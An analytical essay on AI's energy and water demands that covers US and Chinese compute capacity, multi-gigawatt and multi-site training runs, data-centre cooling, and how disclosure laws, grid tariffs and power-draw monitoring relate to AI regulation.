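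China is adding far more power than the United States but has far fewer good chips. It connected 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to an energy analyst quoted in the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83% of the increase, and they produce less electricity per gigawatt than plants that can run all day. But China also added 54 GW of coal and gas power.

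Despite this, Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, including its domestically made chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large Chinese site that uses Huawei's chips. Its computing equipment has 170 MW of power capacity and provides computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

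That comes to 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would need about 1.2 kilowatts if it reaches the million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects at its planned 1.2 GW. China has enough power to use nearly twice as much electricity for the same work, which partly makes up for its less efficient chips.

China's frontier developers would gain little from more electricity at present but a great deal from more chips, because plentiful power can't make up for a chip shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei this year and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. Chinese developers have also cancelled many data-centre projects, and senior officials have warned against building too many.

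This could change if China could import more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping US export controls, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. With that many chips, China's ability to power them quickly would become an advantage, and American developers would have more to lose from a slow grid than they do now.

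### Training runs of 10 GW

Even if the United States has enough power overall, one training run may need more than any single site can get. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's data, estimated that the largest runs drew 100 to 150 MW in 2025. It projected that they would draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. Ostrovsky's figure is 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue.

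These forecasts are closer than they look. From 150 MW in 2025, power demand would reach 4.8 GW in 2030 if it doubled every year, or nearly 10 GW if it grew 2.3 times a year. Neither is certain, because the largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was Grok 4, from a year earlier. Either developers have trained larger models without revealing their size, or the trend has slowed.

A single 10 GW data centre would need more power than the largest US power plant can produce (about 7 GW) or the country's biggest transmission corridors can carry over long distances (6 to 7 GW). The record for power capacity at one data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If it kept doubling at that pace from New Carlisle's 1,037 MW in November 2026, it would reach 10 GW in the second half of 2029. The cloud company Crusoe says its 1.8 GW project in Wyoming could eventually grow to 10 GW.

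Developers could instead split a run between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through an example with 23 data centres next to gas plants in the eastern United States. Each plant has 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre link the sites. For each update to the model:

1. Every site takes a share of the training text and runs it through its own copy of the model.
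2. It calculates how to adjust the parameters to improve the model's predictions.
3. The sites exchange their adjustments around the network and combine them.
4. Each site applies the combined adjustment, so all the copies stay identical.

The example run lasts 100 days and makes about 1.8 million updates, or one nearly every five seconds. For each update, signals take about 24 milliseconds to travel around the network. Sending the adjustments for a model with 72 trillion parameters takes nearly 200 milliseconds more, even at 6 million gigabits per second, which is 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The exchange would therefore lengthen the run by at most 5%, or five days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centres.

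Training across multiple sites already works to some extent on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because sites can generate answers separately and exchange data less often.

The drawbacks of splitting a training run across sites are mostly practical. More links mean more failures, and the developer needs permits in many places for both the buildings and the fibre. A future training method might also need more communication than the network can carry. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can before they split a run. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) suggests ten blocks of 1 GW, which is probably more realistic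 than 23 smaller sites.

Splitting a training run across sites avoids the limits of one power plant or transmission line, but the developer still needs 10 GW in total. The plants in the example have spare capacity because they run mainly at peak times, when other customers need them. One produces only 2% of what it could in a year. The data centres would have to cut their demand at peak times or use their own backup power, so multi-site training works best with flexible demand.

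The total looks achievable for one developer. *Scaling Intelligence* projects more than 50 GW of AI capacity in the United States by 2030. In its 2024 study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI assumed that one company could obtain 10% to 40% of the available supply for a single training run. That would be 5 to 20 GW, enough for one or two companies to train at 10 GW but not for five to do so at once.

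### Water

By this test, water rarely limits frontier development, because a developer that can't get enough of it can usually cool with air instead. If dry cooling raises the 1 GW site's electricity use by 8%, in line with the comparison of two Nevada sites, the extra power costs about $42 million a year at $60 per megawatt-hour, or roughly 0.5% of the site's yearly cost. A developer would pay that to avoid a wait like the one in the Indiana development district, where a new water supply is due in 2031.

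The choice is harder where power is also short. Company figures suggest that water cooling saves 25% to 35% of a site's electricity in hot weather. If so, a site that gives up water and can't expand its grid connection might have to cut its computing by a quarter or more in the hottest hours. More water would then allow more computing, but only because it would free up electricity.

Residents' opposition over water can also delay a project, even where the supply is adequate. The IEA reports that local concerns about issues including the environment and electricity bills blocked or delayed 20 American data-centre projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. At $45 billion per gigawatt, that is about 2 GW. The agency does not say how much of the opposition was about water.

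### What a year's delay would mean

The computation used for the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to *Scaling Intelligence*. It would keep growing for a while without extra power, because chips do more work per watt each year and developers can train for longer. The paper's forecast assumes that efficiency improves by 33% to 52% a year and that runs get 10% to 20% longer, which together would raise training computation by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in a year when power stayed flat.

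The table compares that case with a slowdown in which power grows by half. The last column converts the shortfall into time at the usual rate of growth.

| Power for the largest run over the year | Growth in training compute | Time behind the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.3 to 2.9 times, as the trend requires | 4.2 times | None |
| Grows 1.5 times | 2.2 to 2.7 times | About 4 to 5 months |
| Stays flat | 1.5 to 1.8 times | About 7 to 9 months |

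A year with no new power would therefore leave the largest run with 35% to 43% of the computation it would otherwise have had. After power growth returned to its usual rate, training would stay seven to nine months behind unless developers found a way to catch up. This estimate assumes that enough chips would have been available. If a memory shortage were already limiting developers, a power delay would set them back less.

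A developer could also protect its main training run by diverting computing capacity from other work. Final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, so a similar company could double or triple that share for one model. It would have to run fewer experiments or serve fewer users, and fewer experiments could slow the discovery of better training methods. A power shortage might therefore hold back later models more than the one in training, and that effect would be very hard for outsiders to measure.

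## Energy and water in the regulation of AI

Governments regulate AI's electricity and water use mainly by requiring operators to report it and by deciding who may connect to a grid or water system, and on what terms. Some researchers have proposed that governments also monitor power draw to check compliance with limits on training the most capable models. Reporting laws depend on meter readings from each site, and utilities need a site's peak demand to assess a new connection. To check a limit on training, a government has to know what the chips are computing, and electricity meters don't record that.

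### What disclosure laws would show about one model

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with a power demand above 500 kW to report their energy and water use. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that only 36% of them, about 770 sites, had done so by April. The European Commission judged 80% of the data reliable, so less than a third of the data it had asked for was usable.

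The public sees only national totals because the Commission adopted, almost word for word, a clause proposed by Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope that makes every site's figures confidential. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could break EU transparency rules, and in May, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to drop it (Joyner and Schmidt (2026), in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). People close to the Commission said it feared that operators would stop reporting if the data became public. Nearly two-thirds of sites don't report anyway, so secrecy doesn't seem to have secured much cooperation.

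A new label will make some information about each data centre public. The European Commission proposed the rating scheme on 21 September, and the Parliament and the member states then had two months to scrutinise it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The July draft, summarised in Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), grades power usage effectiveness (PUE) and water usage effectiveness (WUE) from A to G, with the first labels due by 15 August 2027. An A requires a PUE of at most 1.15 and a WUE of at most 0.10 litres per kilowatt-hour, while a PUE above 1.90 or a WUE above 1.00 results in a G.

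A site that matched Google's worldwide average PUE of 1.09 and WUE of 1.15 would get an A for energy and a G for water, which is useful information for a town with a strained water supply. But the label covers only the building. The scheme ignores the efficiency of the computing equipment, so a site full of idle servers could still get an A, as Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) pointed out about the March draft. The Commission may add equipment indicators and auditing after a review in 2028. It is also consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December and plans a proposal for the second quarter of 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

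The EU's AI Act comes closer to what a researcher would want, because it applies to models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that after the July amendment the Act still requires providers of general-purpose models to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". Providers that don't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources they used.

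The EU AI Act doesn't define what providers should count in the energy figure they document for a model. For Llama 3.1 405B, a provider could justify anything from 22 GWh for the GPUs alone to 39 GWh for the whole system. Including experiments and failed attempts could raise the figure several times over, and it's unclear from the wording whether to count the energy used to serve the model. Providers have to show this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. A separate annex lists what they must tell companies that build products on their models, and that list doesn't include energy.

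Several US states passed reporting laws this year. New Jersey requires data centres to report their energy and water use to state regulators every six months (Nieto-Munoz, 2026, *Data centers must report water, energy use under new law*). The reports don't have to be independently checked, which an environmental campaigner criticised in an article republished by Good Good Good. Nebraska requires yearly reports to a state department and a legislative committee, according to NCEL (2026), a network of environmentally minded state legislators. The May version of a California reporting bill would have published operators' data only in anonymised totals, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

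The EIA's proposed national survey, Form EIA-872, would cover far more sites. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that a campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also count as a data centre. Filing would take about nine hours a year and cost roughly $830 per site, by the agency's figures. The survey would start in 2027 with data for 2026, and comments are open until 26 January.

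In April, the EIA (2026) told Senator Warren that it planned to make a national survey mandatory. According to Voltgrid News, however, the November notice doesn't include the questions or specify whether companies will have to answer. In its pilots, the agency asked about yearly electricity use, PUE, servers and on-site generation. If the final form includes these questions, it would capture the gas turbines that utilities' meters miss, and Berkeley Lab could check its shipment-based estimates against real readings.

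| Rule | What operators or providers report | Who sees the details | What it shows about one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Energy and water for each site | Authorities | Nothing |
| EU label, from 2027 | PUE, WUE and a few other indicators for each site | Everyone | How efficient the building is, if people know where the model runs |
| EU AI Act | Energy use of each general-purpose model | Authorities, on request | One figure, with no fixed boundary |
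| New Jersey and Nebraska laws | Energy and water for each site | State officials | At most, the total for a site that may run many models |
| Proposed EIA survey | Energy and other data for each site | The EIA, which would publish only totals | Nothing |

Even if all the site data were published, readers could not work out the energy used per reply, because each site runs many models and each model runs at many sites. Only the developer can match machines to models, as Google did for its Gemini study. To compare models, lawmakers would have to require that calculation from developers, with a common measurement boundary and separate figures for training and serving.

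### How users respond to energy labels

If developers published comparable figures, some users would probably act on them. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, ran an experiment in which 365 people chose between a large language model and a small, more efficient one. Showing the models' energy use multiplied the odds of choosing the small one by more than 12. For example, if 20% of people would have chosen it without that information, a twelvefold increase in the odds would raise the share to 75%.

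People who chose the small model wrote similar prompts to those who chose the large one, so they didn't treat the greener choice as permission to use the model more. But they were less satisfied and rated the quality lower. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, meaning that the "eco-friendly" description itself made the model seem worse. Participants picked their own model, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If the effect is real, many people might return to the large model after a few days.

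Labels on ordinary chat would also save little energy, because short replies use so little. Labels would do more good on coding agents and video generators, but nobody has reliable figures for those.

Labels would also spread mistakes in published figures. The paper's introduction says that one GPT-3 response uses half a litre of water, but Li and colleagues estimated that amount for 10 to 50 responses.

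### Permission to build

Most of the rules that American states and towns adopted this year concern who pays for new infrastructure and whether a project may go ahead. On 21 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed seven bills on data centres. The laws require data centres to pay their share of grid upgrades, help bring new clean energy onto the grid, and pay for any work needed to supply them with water, according to Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026). Data centres also lose blanket exemptions from environmental review.

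Newsom had vetoed earlier bills on data centres, and CalMatters' *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026) links his change of course to growing public anger. *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that communities across the state were already moving to ban or pause new sites. Maine nearly became the first state to temporarily ban new data centres. Its governor vetoed the bill because it did not exempt a project already under way, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*.

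National and EU policy has mostly favoured building data centres faster. A July 2025 US executive order aimed to speed up federal permits for them. The European Commission wants to triple data centre capacity and has proposed capping public consultation on large projects at 90 days.

A moratorium requires no measurement beyond a definition of what it bans, but a water permit requires an estimate of demand on the busiest day. Operators can provide this estimate, but rules often require other figures instead. In May, the California bill called for applicants to report their total yearly water use and how much of it would be drinking water. A yearly total would not show a summer peak like the one at the Wisconsin site.

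Large-load tariffs are special prices and conditions for very large electricity customers. Under a typical tariff, the customer signs a long contract, pays a deposit and pays for most of the capacity it reserves, even if it doesn't use it. These tariffs are the easiest of the rules to enforce because the utility only needs to know how much capacity the customer reserved and how much electricity its meter recorded.

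They also discourage customers from reserving too much. Dutch data centres use only about a third of the grid capacity they have reserved, according to research cited in SOMO's *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*. If a tariff made them pay for at least 80% of their reserved capacity, they would pay for about 2.4 times what they use and have a reason to give some back.

*Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that tariffs of this kind are spreading, but that public hostility, changing state policies and the way utilities earn money complicate them. Regulated utilities earn a return on what they build, so they have little reason to question a customer whose request justifies a new power line.

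Tariffs deal less well with the cost of new power plants, which serve everyone on a grid. In October, the US Department of Energy urged PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, to track whether each large project opens, shrinks or is cancelled (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). PJM could then charge for new plants according to who caused the need for them. New Jersey has already created a separate electricity rate that makes data centres cover the costs of their own demand, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck.

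### Do data centres raise other people's bills?

Two well-known studies seem to disagree about whether growing electricity demand raises costs. Researchers at Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that in states where demand had grown fastest since 2019, average electricity prices had tended to rise less or fall after inflation. The same year, Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, calculated that existing and expected data centres had added about $9.3 billion to the cost of one year's generating capacity, or 63% of the total cost.

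Both results can be correct. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, so a new customer can lower other customers' bills by sharing that cost, but it can also raise them if the utility has to build new lines. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its network and sells 20 TWh, so that each kilowatt-hour carries 5 cents of network costs. If a data centre buys another 2 TWh and needs no new lines, the charge falls to about 4.5 cents. If it needs lines that cost $200 million a year, and the utility spreads that cost over all its customers, the charge rises to about 5.5 cents.

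In PJM, the grid operator buys generating capacity through an auction to make sure that enough power plants will be available at peak times. The most expensive plant it needs sets the price for nearly all of them, so when capacity is short, a small increase in expected demand can raise the payment to nearly every plant on the grid. The monitor arrived at the $9.3 billion by recalculating the auction with data centres removed from the demand forecast.

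Both methods have weaknesses. The Berkeley Lab study compares states, and cheap electricity attracts large customers, so low prices may have caused some of the growth in demand. It also covers years when many grids had spare capacity, and ends before the higher PJM payments began in June 2025. The monitor's calculation assumes that power companies would have offered capacity from the same plants if the forecast had included no data centres. Some of those data centres may never open, but customers pay for the capacity anyway.

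The monitor's result is the better guide for decisions about new sites wherever capacity is already short, as in PJM. A data centre that pays for its own connection could lower its neighbours' bills if the grid has spare power plants and lines.

### Whether local rules slow frontier work

Charging developers more for electricity will hardly slow them, because a tariff that raised the price from $60 to $72 per megawatt-hour would add only about 1.3% to the yearly cost of a 1 GW site. Speculators who have no chips or customers would struggle much more with the deposits. If they withdrew, the queue for grid connections could shorten for everyone else.

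Refusing permission to build a data center has more effect, because chips lose value while construction is delayed. But a developer refused in one county can apply in the next, in another state or in the Gulf. A single town's moratorium mostly moves the data center elsewhere, along with its jobs and tax revenue. Only restrictions in many places at once, or on a site close to opening, would be likely to delay a frontier developer much. Even then, the developer could rent computing capacity in an existing building, leaving a smaller company to wait for capacity.

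None of these rules is meant to slow AI. A developer that pays for its power lines and uses recycled water has addressed the concerns behind them, regardless of which models it trains in its data center.

### Power draw as evidence of training

A large training site is hard to hide, because it needs a substation or its own power plant and a lot of cooling equipment. Utilities can see the demand on their meters, and analysts can estimate it from satellite images. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring and remote sensing among ten ways to check whether countries are complying with an AI agreement. Governments can use both, at least to some extent, without the permission of the country they are monitoring.

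The United States is building some of the necessary records for other reasons. According to 商傳媒, federal regulators have approved a requirement that utilities list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. In November, NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, and PJM each sent the regulators proposals on large computing loads (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Grid operators worry about stability when such sites suddenly switch away from the grid.

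The table shows the largest training run that a site at each reporting threshold could complete in 100 days if its total power draw equals the threshold and all its chips work on one model. The calculation uses the earlier estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 55 to 125 GWh on B200 chips.

| Threshold | Energy in 100 days | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| 500 kW (EU reporting) | 1.2 GWh | 1 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
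| 1 MW (proposed EIA survey) | 2.4 GWh | 2 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 50 MW (US large-load register) | 120 GWh | 1 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP |

A site just too small for the American register could therefore train a model as large as recent frontier models in a little over three months. The lower thresholds would cover every site of that size, but AI regulators may not be able to use the data. The law that protects answers to the EIA's survey allows their use only for statistics, so the agency could have readings from every large site in the country and be unable to share any of them with an AI regulator.

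The power a site draws sets an upper limit on its computation. A site that draws 100 MW for 90 days uses 216 GWh, enough for a training run of 1.7 to 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. It could instead use that energy to answer 720 billion short chatbot messages or to mine cryptocurrency.

A data center's pattern of power use gives some clues about whether it is training or serving models. Pre-training lacks the daily rhythm of serving, but its power use swings sharply from moment to moment. The data center's operator can smooth out those swings with batteries, and grid operators want it to. Reinforcement learning is also harder than pre-training to tell apart from serving.

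The AI Act already allows the Commission to treat estimated energy use as partial evidence of how much computation went into training a model, which is one criterion for classifying the model as a systemic risk. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have capabilities that qualify them for this class. A training run of 10^25 FLOP on recent chips uses roughly 6 to 12 GWh. Because this estimate spans a factor of two, an energy figure could distinguish a run of 10^25 FLOP from one of 10^26, but not from one of 1.5 × 10^25.

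Efficiency gains are a bigger problem for any fixed limit on power. Suppose governments capped the power draw of training runs at 100 MW today. If efficiency keeps improving 3.8-fold a year, as in the earlier estimate, a developer could match today's 100 MW run with 26 MW in one year, 7 MW in two and less than 2 MW in three. Governments could lower the limit, but they would soon have to inspect hundreds of ordinary data centres. The efficiency trend may slow, and it describes catching up with existing models, which is easier than building better ones.

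A developer could also split a run across sites. Twenty 5 MW buildings could share a 100 MW run without any of them appearing in the American register. The buildings would need fast links, which inspectors could look for, though training methods that need less communication would make those links harder to spot.

Power data would help inspectors choose which sites to inspect and catch a country that declared 200 MW of AI computing while using 800 MW, but inspectors could not tell from it whether a declared site was keeping to the rules. For that, they would need evidence from inside the data centre. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later compare the records with the developer's account.

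### Scarcity as a brake

Some people who worry about advanced AI might welcome a shortage of power. It would slow every developer on the same grid without anyone having to agree on which capabilities are dangerous. Power plants and transmission lines take years to build, so governments can see growth coming and would have more time to write rules and test models. It is also harder to end a physical shortage by lobbying than to remove a regulation that way.

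The time gained would probably be short. If power for the largest training run did not grow for a year, the run would be set back by seven to nine months on the earlier estimate, and by less if memory chips were the limit. Developers would keep improving their methods in the meantime, and could combine those improvements with the delayed power when it arrived. Progress might then jump just when regulators had got used to a slower pace.

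A shortage of electricity for computing also slows useful work. A developer might take computing from safety research for its main training run, and hospitals and universities would pay more to rent computing. Countries with plenty of electricity would gain an advantage regardless of their safety rules, and developers would have another reason to build there.

A rule based on capability or risk can target the models that pose the most danger. For example, a government could require a developer to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and to delay its release until its safeguards work. Such tests can miss things, and a developer may know more than its regulator about how to pass them. But a small, efficient model that failed would face the same restrictions as a large one, while a power limit wouldn't affect it. If governments want more time before the next generation of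 models, an agreed pause with inspections would be better than relying on delays in the supply of electrical transformers, which could end before the safety work is finished.
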